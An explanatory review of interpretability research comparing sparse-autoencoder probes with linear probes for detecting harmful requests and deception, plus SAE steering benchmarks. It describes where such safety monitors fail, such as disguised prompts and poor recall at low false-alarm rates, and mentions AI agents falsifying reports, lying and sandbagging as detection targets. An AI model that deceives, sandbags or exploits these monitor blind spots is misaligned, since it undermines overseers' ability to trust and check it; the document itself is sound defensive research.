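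The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the OOD data. Single latents did much worse, and most could not fit the training data, although the best one from an improved SAE came close to the dense probe in some cases. K-sparse probes were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but their performance dropped more than the dense probe's on the OOD data.

The report gives two figures for how many latents a good probe needs. Its summary says about 20 are needed to fit the training data, while its detailed results say that five or more close most of the gap to the dense probe. Both can be true if five latents leave a small gap that takes another 15 to close. Either way, some of the gap on out-of-distribution data remained.

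A further test separated the effect of using few latents from the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error. The team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activation x̂ instead of the original x, and measured how much performance it lost:

| AUROC lost by probing the reconstruction | Training data | Familiar test data | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
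| SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

This probe could use every active latent, so a limit on k cannot explain why it did worse. The SAE seems to discard information that hardly matters on familiar prompts but helps on unfamiliar ones.

A loss of 0.048 would lower the dense probe's OOD score from 0.999 to about 0.951. Both numbers look high, but the difference can matter a great deal to a monitor that must raise few false alarms. Suppose the monitor's cutoff flags 1% of harmless prompts. Every harmful prompt that it misses then ranks below all of that 1%, which puts a minimum on the share of harmful-harmless pairs in the wrong order:

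share of harmful prompts missed × 0.01 ≤ 1 − AUROC

With an AUROC of 0.999, the right-hand side is 0.001, so the monitor misses at most 10% of harmful prompts. With an AUROC of 0.951, it is 0.049, and the formula no longer rules out missing all of them. In practice, a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a linear probe for detecting falsified reports by AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases when the cutoff allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the cutoff allowed 1%.

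### Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data

After the first disappointing results, the team suspected that its SAEs might lack latents for concepts that mostly come up in chat. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had been trained on that model's activations, but those activations came from general text formatted as user prompts, not from conversations that included the model's replies.

Smith and colleagues tried to improve the SAE probes in two ways, by training new SAEs from scratch on chat data and by fine-tuning the existing ones on it. Both helped about equally, and the team used fine-tuning from then on because it was easier. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between SAE probes and the dense probe. The loss from probing the reconstruction fell by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped more by concentrating the concept in fewer latents than by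 preserving more of the activation.

Several variations on fine-tuning made no clear difference to the probes:

- starting from SAEs trained on the base model instead of the chat model;
- starting from an earlier point in the SAE's training, so that the total amount of training stayed the same;
- resetting some latents to random values, in case the existing ones were too settled to learn new concepts;
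- adding the prompts used to train the probes to the fine-tuning data.

The last result is surprising because the SAE was trained directly on the relevant kind of text. Smith and colleagues thought their setup might be too noisy to reveal differences, and that a larger probing dataset might show some. Resetting latents lowered the autointerp scores, but the resulting SAEs still gave better probes than the originals. The team advised others to take an SAE trained on general text and fine-tune it on a little chat data.

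Tillman and Mossing also trained OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o on conversations, using 7.7 billion tokens of them after 136 billion tokens of general text. Its probes, too, still generalized poorly to some unfamiliar text.

### The question-mark latent

The SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues checked and found that Alpaca contained questions, while the HarmBench prompts were all instructions. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and made the formatting of the two sets uniform before the final comparison.

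The dense probe was trained on data that an SAE had helped to clean, which complicates the comparison. Without the cleaning, it would presumably have used the question marks as well and generalised less well, so the final scores understate what SAEs contributed to the project. But the scores don't show that an SAE probe would have done better on the uncleaned data, because a sparse probe built from the latents with the largest differences would have included the question-mark latent too.

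The team doubted that it would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless it had read through the prompts. But Kantamneni and colleagues had used simple methods, without an SAE, to find similar faults, and Smith and colleagues thought those methods would probably have worked here. They also pointed out that, because the fault is in the data, researchers could look for it with an SAE for a small open model and then train the probe on the larger model they want to monitor.

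### Deception probes

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made a similar comparison in early 2025. According to Smith and colleagues, it found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes. Because deception differs from harmful intent, this finding makes it less likely that the DeepMind result was specific to one task.

A more recent test found almost no difference, mainly because both kinds of probe failed. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples of honest and deceptive answers, with lies that ranged from fabrication to omission and exaggeration. They then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The model was Gemma-2-27B, and the SAE came from Gemma Scope, with about 131,000 latents and no chat fine-tuning. Logistic regression had these AUROCs:

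| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying that it has dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The middle two rows are close to guessing, and the last row is worse than guessing because the probes tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues recovered some of the missing information by asking the model whether its last answer had been deceptive and training a new probe on its activations for each kind of lie. This raised the AUROC to between 0.61 and 0.92, with or without the SAE. The original probes therefore failed largely because they didn't carry over from one kind of lie to another, which is where the sparse probes were supposed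 to help.

### Choosing components by their meaning

The DeepMind team chose latents by a statistical rule, without considering whether the latents' descriptions were related to harm. Marks thought people should help make the choice by including or excluding latents according to what they mean, which he considered a fair test of interpretability.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) ran a test of this kind without an SAE. They split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. For each of the top 100 components, a language model read the examples at the two extremes, described the contrast between them, and rated how useful the component would be for detecting deception in new settings. It gave low ratings to components that seemed to reflect wording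 or topic. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that had the highest rating in two separate runs and trained a probe only on those.

All the training examples came from role-playing scenarios. On a new scenario, in which the model reports on its own insider trading, the AUROC rose from 0.706 with a probe on the full activation to 0.881 with a probe on the 19 components. On examples of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly at a task, it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. Choosing components with the help of labelled examples from the new settings raised the scores further, to 0.929 and 0.832 respectively. A probe on the 19 components with the most variance did far worse than the one on the 19 chosen by meaning, so the improvement did not come just from using fewer components.

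These results support part of the DeepMind team's original idea, since a probe limited to a few meaningful directions generalised better. But they come from one model and one training set, and SAE latents may not offer the same benefit. When Kantamneni and colleagues removed latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant, the gains on unfamiliar text were small.

A study of refusal appears to contradict the DeepMind result more directly. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for latents that cause a model to refuse a request, by measuring how changes to each latent affected the start of its answer. They kept seven latents in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered across several kinds of harmful request. They then trained classifiers on plainly worded prompts and tested them on plain and disguised ones:

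| Model | Classifier | Plain prompts | Disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Dense probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Refusal latents | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense probe | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal latents | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The two experiments seem to differ in which answers count as correct. Yeo and colleagues used only disguised prompts that had got the model to comply, and they expected a good classifier to rate these as harmless, as the model's own refusal mechanism apparently did. The dense probe on Llama rated nearly all of them harmful, which would be correct by the DeepMind team's labels, since those don't depend on the model's response. The refusal latents are therefore better evidence of whether a model will refuse than of whether a request is harmful.

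### A baseline with almost no room above it

The dense probe scored about 0.999 on the OOD set, so the experiment could show that SAE probes were worse but not that they were much better. It also tested only one concept in one model, and Smith and colleagues declined to generalize the result to all unfamiliar data.

The team's OOD set may have been fairly easy for a dense probe. Many of the disguises they tried were variations on one type, so the held-out ones may have resembled those in the training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes for harmful requests can fail badly on data from new sources. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of seven models from three families. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, which they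 had not seen in training. When the researchers replaced the harmful content with something innocuous but kept the sentence structure, the classifiers still labeled most of the prompts harmful, which suggests that they had learned phrasing more than intent.

Accuracy and AUROC are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues used a fixed cutoff. A classifier can rank prompts well yet miss most harmful ones if its cutoff is wrong for the new data. But Tsatsos also found weak rankings in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026). Tsatsos trained probes for four base models on 450 prompts and tested them on OR-Bench, one of the sources in the DeepMind team's OOD set. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.84. At their default cutoff, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. A cutoff that caught 90%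 of the harmful prompts in the original dataset caught only 19 to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

The DeepMind probe had about nine times as many training examples as Tsatsos used, and its training examples included disguised harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. That may be why it did so much better, in which case its near-perfect score is due as much to the training data as to the use of a linear probe. These results don't by themselves favour SAEs, because neither Tsatsos nor Wang and colleagues tested them. Harder datasets would give an SAE probe more room to outperform a dense probe, but in the deception tests by Moustafa and colleagues, where the dense probe left plenty of room for improvement, the SAE probe did no better.

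## Why would a linear probe beat an SAE, and does that count against SAEs?

Part of the linear probe's lead counts against SAEs as researchers now train them. SAEs lose information that matters on unfamiliar prompts, and they miss features even in artificial data designed to suit them. The rest may come from the task, because the human label "harmful" may not match a concept the model uses. Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes but could not say how much each contributed.

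### Information that the SAE loses

To see how an SAE can lose what a linear probe needs, take the small dictionary from earlier, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and allow one active latent. Two texts have slightly different activations:

| Activation | Raw scores of A, B, C | Reconstruction | Score of a probe along (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.6, 4.3) | 2.6, 4.3, 5 | (3, 4) | +0.5 |
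| (3.4, 3.7) | 3.4, 3.7, 5 | (3, 4) | −0.5 |

C has the highest score on both texts, at strength 5, so no classifier that works from the latents or the reconstruction can tell the texts apart. The linear probe can, because it measures the activation along a direction at right angles to C. The SAE still does well by the usual measure, with a squared error of 0.25 on each text, about 1% of the activation's squared length. The training loss depends only on the size of the error, not on whether a later classifier needs the missing part.

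A commenter on the DeepMind post argued from this that an SAE probe can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can. That is nearly right, but an SAE's cutoffs let its probe make some distinctions that a linear probe cannot. In the same dictionary, C is active on (3, 4) and (1.5, 2) and inactive on (5, 0) and (0, 5), and no straight line separates the active points from the inactive ones. Detecting harmful requests evidently did not require such a boundary, since the DeepMind team's linear probe was almost perfect.

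Information lost in the SAE's reconstructions explains some of the gap, since even a linear probe did worse on unfamiliar prompts when the team trained it on them. That loss doesn't explain why limiting a probe to a few latents didn't improve generalisation, as the team had expected it would.

### The team's four explanations

Smith and colleagues listed four possible reasons for the sparse probes' poor results on unfamiliar prompts:

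| Explanation | Where the fault would lie |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple function of a few of the model's concepts | In the task, or in the whole idea of SAEs |
| The SAE has latents for the right concepts, but they are not clean | In how people train SAEs today |
| The SAE has no latents for some of the directions needed | In how people train SAEs today |
| Spurious patterns have latents too, so a sparse probe may pick those | In how the probe selects its latents |

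Unclean latents and missing directions are the more hopeful explanations, because better training might fix them. If harmful intent is not a simple function of a few concepts, even a perfect SAE would fail. A linear probe can find a weighted sum of a hundred concepts, because that sum is a single direction in the activation, but a probe limited to 20 latents can only approximate it. The team thought this could be a fundamental problem with SAEs, since people want them to isolate concepts like harmful intent. They also thought "harmful intent" could be a vague category that depends on the labellers' values, although it would then be surprising that the linear probe generalised so well.

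If spurious patterns were to blame, researchers could remove the latents that represent them. Smith and colleagues pointed out that they had in effect already done this by cleaning the data, which also helped the dense probe.

Artificial data can rule out some of these explanations. In *SynthSAEBench*, every target is a single linear feature with exact labels, so the target cannot be too complex or too vague. The best SAE still did clearly worse than linear probes, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built the benchmark, blame the design and training of SAEs. Their SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, and an SAE that is short of latents can lower its error by mixing several features into one latent. They chose this shortage because SAEs for language models probably have it too. The result shows that faults in SAEs are enough to produce a gap, but not that they produced the one DeepMind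 found.

A later test on the same artificial data may explain why the gap appeared mainly on unfamiliar prompts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared the latents' directions with the true ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The trained SAEs averaged only 0.56 to 0.79, yet probes on 16 latents detected single features with more than 99% accuracy in almost every SAE. Imperfect latents hardly hurt a probe when the test data resemble the training data, and the DeepMind team's sparse probes were also nearly perfect on familiar prompts.

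### Absorption, splitting and low sensitivity

Latents can be unclean in several ways. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described one that they called feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. They examined how Gemma Scope SAEs represent the first letter of a word. One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent for "short" was active instead.

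The "short" latent's direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the main latent's did. But it activated about five times as strongly on this word, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent.

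Absorption follows from the reward for sparsity. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The activation on "short" is then p + q. The SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

| | Latents active on "short" | Sum of strengths (L1) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for p and q | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
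| One latent along p + q | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 |

Either penalty is lower with the single latent, and merging the directions causes no error because "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more often in larger and sparser SAEs. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched a linear probe at identifying first letters.

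A latent for danger might similarly fail to fire on some dangerous prompts because more specific latents fire instead. A probe on the SAE's latents could compensate by including those specific latents, but it could learn to use only the ones that appear in its training data. Absorption would then hurt the probe most on prompts unlike those it was trained on. This fits the DeepMind result, but the team did not report checking for absorption.

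Feature splitting is a milder problem. In one Gemma Scope SAE, "starts with L" split into one latent for lower-case l and another for upper-case L. A probe that uses only one of them misses many words and does much worse than a probe that uses both. Chanin and colleagues did not consider this serious, since people can easily find both latents, but it means a sparse probe needs more latents.

A latent has low sensitivity if it is often inactive on text that fits its description, as the "living room" latent was on French text. Absorption is one cause, and sparsity itself seems to be another. In the first-letter tests, latents from SAEs with a low L0 tended to be seldom wrong when active but to miss many words. People can easily overlook this problem when they judge a latent by the passages on which it is most active. Suppose a latent is active on 20 of 100 harmful requests and on no harmless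 ones. The other 80 harmful requests tie with the harmless ones at zero, so the latent's AUROC is only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss to discourage absorption. A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, and each smaller one consists of the first latents of the next. Every dictionary has to rebuild the activation without help from the later latents:

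loss = sum over sizes m of ‖x − (reconstruction from the first m latents)‖²

(The full loss also has a term that keeps latents from going unused.) Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the latent for "starts with S", with direction p, and the full dictionary adds a latent for "short". On the word "short", the activation is again p + q. If the "starts with S" latent is inactive, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing, so its squared error is 2. If that latent is active at strength 1, only q is missing and the error is 1. The full dictionary can have zero error either way, so absorption now adds 1 to the loss.

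On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard ones and did better at sparse probing and at removing a chosen concept from the model, though their reconstructions were slightly less accurate. Bussmann and colleagues took the improvements as evidence that flaws that had looked fundamental can have simple fixes, and the DeepMind team mentioned the design as a hopeful sign.

The results on concept removal are less secure than those on absorption. Chanin found that two of the removal tests in SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests, are unreliable. One scored an ideal SAE, built from the true features of artificial data, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. On the other, SAEs often scored worse the longer they trained. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents in *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, but even they fell short of the linear probes. *Attribution-Guided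 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the Matryoshka design doesn't guarantee that another training run will produce the same useful features. The harmful-request experiment used Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, so it is unknown how a Matryoshka SAE would have done.

### Would a perfect SAE have done better?

Marks doubted that the experiment tested SAEs at all. He argued that even if an SAE split every activation into understandable latents and left nothing out, sparse probes on those latents might not generalise much better than dense ones. He thought the team had really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that the arguments for this idea had been fairly weak from the start. If the idea is false, the result has implications for interpretability in general, and replacing SAEs with another method of finding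 concepts would not help.

Nanda replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content with SAE probes that did slightly worse than linear probes, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a true concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. He also stressed that this experiment was only one of several reasons he changed his mind.

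The result for the probe on reconstructions supports Nanda. That probe wasn't limited to a small set of concepts, so Marks's objection doesn't apply, and it would have matched a probe on the original activations if the SAE had reconstructed them perfectly. For the sparse probes, Marks has the stronger case. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become much less sure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They also described the gap as small for probes with five or more latents. Marks did agree that poor reconstruction and unclean latents are evidence against SAEs in particular.

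### The model's concept and the labellers' concept

The same commenter also suggested that the model might use a concept close to harmful intent but not identical to it, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent". This concept might have a correlation of 0.98 with the labels. An SAE that found it would be working correctly, but its latent would still lose to a probe trained on the labels. There would also be no reason to expect a sparse probe to generalise better, because the new test set uses the labellers' concept too. The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign troops have a slightly different idea of honour. Understanding their idea helps the general predict what they will do, but doesn't help make them fight by the general's idea.

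The commenter suggested using SAEs to predict the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. The refusal study by Yeo and colleagues came close to this, and its latents tracked the model's behaviour better than a dense probe. This is one study, and it used latents chosen for their effect on refusal, but the result is what one would expect if the model's concept differs from the labellers'.

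Researchers can also avoid this problem by choosing a task for which they already know what the model computes. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model relies on which name is repeated and where it appears. For each name and position, Makelov and colleagues used labelled examples to compute a direction, which was the average activation on sentences with that property minus the overall average. They then compared how well these directions and SAE latents worked for editing what the model represents.

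Some of the SAEs were about as good as the labelled directions, which supports the view that SAEs do better when the target is something the model uses. However, those SAEs were trained on the same narrow kind of sentence, and GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards. Makelov and colleagues also saw SAEs split what looked like a single concept into many latents.

### Tests with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four SAE designs on 3,200 features placed in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0, which made the task easier than it is with a real model. Three of the four designs still recovered less than a tenth of the features. Some features appeared in about one example in 16 and others in one in 300,000, and almost all the features the SAEs recovered were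 frequent ones.

The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally frequent, it recovered 99.9%. In the same test, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of activations instead of for each one, found 3 of the 3,200. This difference suggests that the failure depends on training details and is not inevitable for SAEs. But TopK may not have the same advantage on real models, since it did not stand out in the same researchers' tests on Gemma.

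These percentages weight rare and common features equally. An SAE that has only the common features may be good enough for many texts, but not for a request that depends on a rare one. The artificial space also has far fewer dimensions than a real model's. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, so each pair of features interferes more in the artificial space. Real models may offset this difference by storing far more features.

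### Random controls

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random. In one control, the decoder's directions stayed random while the encoder learned as usual. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, and the SAE learned only thresholds and decoder directions. A "soft-frozen" control let the decoder's directions move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs:

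| | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, 1 latent | Probing accuracy, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Causal editing measures how well researchers can change one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. Autointerp scores were also close, at 0.88 for the soft-frozen control and 0.90 for the trained SAE.

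According to the paper's summary, the controls match trained SAEs, but this compares the SAEs with whichever control did best on each measure. No single control came close to the trained SAEs on every measure, and all of them fell further behind when the probe used five latents. Across designs, layers and models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on editing.

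The soft-frozen control is also only partly random, because its latents can move toward real features. Suppose a latent's random starting direction is at right angles to a real feature's direction. Adding 0.8 times the first to 0.6 times the second gives a direction that satisfies the limit. Its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6, about 30 times the typical value for a random direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that such a latent has practically no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but a partial match may be enough for these tests. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves.

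Chanin's study of benchmarks, which cites these controls, tested probing on artificial data. SAEs whose directions were closer to the true ones generally had higher probing scores, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved features the SAEs had room to learn. Probing scores therefore partly reflect an SAE's quality, but they reach their ceiling while the SAE is still far from perfect. Chanin could not check autointerp or causal editing in this way, because autointerp needs real text and editing needs a real language model.

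Autointerp scores also don't reliably show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies with random weights. A random copy has learned nothing, so its SAE should have no learned concepts to find. Yet in the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), latents from the trained and random versions had similar autointerp scores. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh noise every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

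The likely reason is that text itself has a sparse structure, which survives in a network with random weights. Latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they represent more abstract concepts, but the autointerp score did not reflect this difference.

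Other studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one by its autointerp scores, and Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random weights in their smaller models. An earlier study of chess-playing models found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find no more in a trained model than in a random one. They first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and later changed the title to one about the flaws in the metrics. So readable descriptions of latents cannot settle whether DeepMind's SAE had found the concepts needed to recognise a harmful request.

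## Does steering with SAE features work better than prompting?

Steering with SAE features is much worse than prompting at getting a model to write about a chosen topic. Wu and colleagues showed this with a benchmark called AxBench in January 2025, two months before the DeepMind team's announcement. In two later studies, choosing the features more carefully closed much of the gap, but steering still did not match prompting.

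Steering tests whether changing a latent changes what the model writes, which classification cannot test. A latent may be active on every text about horses and still have no influence on whether the model writes about horses. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment had shown that some latents do influence the model's output, but a few striking examples can't show how common such latents are.

### How AxBench scores an answer

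Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the automatically generated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. This choice might seem to favour SAEs, since every concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. The other methods learned each concept from 144 training examples. A language model wrote the positive examples by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into its answers.

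The researchers steered the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers of each. They tried 14 strengths for each steering direction, chose the best one on some instructions and measured the result on others. A language model then judged each answer on whether it contained the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction and whether it was fluent, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

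score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0.

| Points | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the same scoring and printed some of the answers. When they turned up a latent for alcohol, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about excessive drinking. This answer lost one point for fluency and scored 1.5. When they turned up a latent for China, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave this answer full points for the concept but none for following the instruction, so it scored 0.

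Because of these zeros, a low average may come from a few good answers and many failures. If one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.167, about what SAEs got in AxBench.

### Prompting far ahead, SAEs near the bottom

For the prompting baseline, a second language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the instruction. They compared it with several methods that learn from the training examples:

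- *Difference-in-means* steers along the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.
- *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains a small correction, W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with relatively few numbers.
- *ReFT-r1*, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for two jobs at once, detecting the concept and making the model write about it.
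- A linear probe trains a direction only to detect the concept, and the researchers then steered along that direction.

The SAE needed no training examples, because the researchers used the latent whose description had supplied the concept. These are the average scores over both models and all four layers:

| Method | Steering score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
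| Difference-in-means | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 on the larger one, while steering with SAEs scored about 0.165 on both. Larger models are usually better at following instructions, which helps prompting but not steering with an SAE latent.

SAEs did worse than both prompting and difference-in-means, a method that does little more than subtract one average from another. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train chat models to do what a prompt asks, but that training can't explain why SAEs also did worse than difference-in-means. Wu and colleagues also counted how often each method beat the SAE on individual concepts. ReFT-r1 had a win rate of 81.8%, and difference-in-means had a win rate of 58.7%.

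Steering methods that don't use SAEs can match prompting. By April 2026, Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which also lists AxBench steering scores, showed HyperSteer slightly ahead of prompting. HyperSteer trains a second network to produce steering vectors from descriptions of concepts. In the two settings for which it has results, it scored 0.742 and 1.091, against 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. A general limit on what changing activations can do therefore doesn't explain the low scores of SAEs.

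### Faulty labels and the difference between detecting and steering

AxBench also tested how well each method detects concepts in text. The linear probe, which was the worst at steering, had an AUROC of 0.940, almost the same as difference-in-means at 0.942 and well above the SAE at 0.695.

However, the SAE's AUROC rose to 0.917 when the researchers used the labelled examples, rather than the descriptions, to pick the latent that best detected each concept. This closed about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. So the SAE usually had a latent that tracked the concept fairly well, but the researchers had chosen a different one based on its description. A latent's description can be too broad, or fit only the passages that activate the latent most strongly. AxBench also used the description to define the concept, so the other methods learned the concept as described, while the SAE had to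 use an existing latent even if its description was inaccurate.

This is partly a defence of SAEs, because the problem is with the autointerp labels and not the dictionary. But it doesn't help much if someone wants to use an SAE without labelled data, since they would need those labels to find a latent. With labelled examples, difference-in-means is slightly better at detection and doesn't require an SAE.

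Faulty labels on the latents can explain most of the SAE's poor detection. But using labelled data to choose the latent that best detects each concept did not improve steering. Latents chosen this way had an average steering score of 0.157, slightly below the 0.165 of latents chosen by description.

The linear probe shows how a direction can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to an activation, and some unrelated property of the text adds a varying amount t of (1, 1):

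activation with the concept = (1, 0) + t × (1, 1)

activation without it = t × (1, 1)

A probe along (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly. The −1 cancels the unrelated property, so the probe scores 1 on the first activation and 0 on the second, whatever t is. But steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which the concept doesn't change. If t has the same average in both groups, difference-in-means gives (1, 0), the change that the concept makes.

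For a similar reason, Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder's directions, not the encoder's, as the SAE's representations of concepts. The encoder's weights are for detecting concepts, so they may include such corrections. AxBench also steered with decoder directions, so the SAE's poor performance there can't be explained by the use of encoder directions.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

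Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench's SAE steering often used the wrong kind of latent. Some latents mainly respond to what is in the input, while others mainly make the model more likely to produce certain words. Autointerp descriptions are usually based on the texts that activate a latent, so they reveal little about its effect on the output.

To tell the two apart, Arad and colleagues first listed the 20 tokens that a latent's direction would promote most if it acted directly on the model's output. (Interpretability researchers call this method the logit lens.) A latent has a high input score if the tokens on which it is most active are mostly on its list. For the output score, the researchers gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and turned the latent up strongly. They then looked at the listed token that ranked highest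 among the model's predictions for the next token:

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability of that token

output score = P with steering − P without steering

Because the vocabulary is very large, the first factor is close to 1 for any highly ranked token, so the output score is roughly the probability that steering gives to one of the latent's words.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary" and had that word at the top of its list. Its input score was 0.82, but its output score was only 0.000005. When the researchers turned it up very high, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consisted of forms of "hair". At a moderate strength, it made the model continue "She saw a" with a fairly natural sentence about a girl's messy hair.

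Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In random samples from every layer of the two Gemma models, input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores were high in the last third. Arad and colleagues also found that steered text contained more of the listed tokens when they kept only latents with high output scores. That result is close to circular, because the output score measures whether steering promotes those tokens. Their AxBench results are a more independent test, because the judge checks for the concept rather than a list of words.

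For the larger Gemma, they compared their own results with those that Wu and colleagues had published:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
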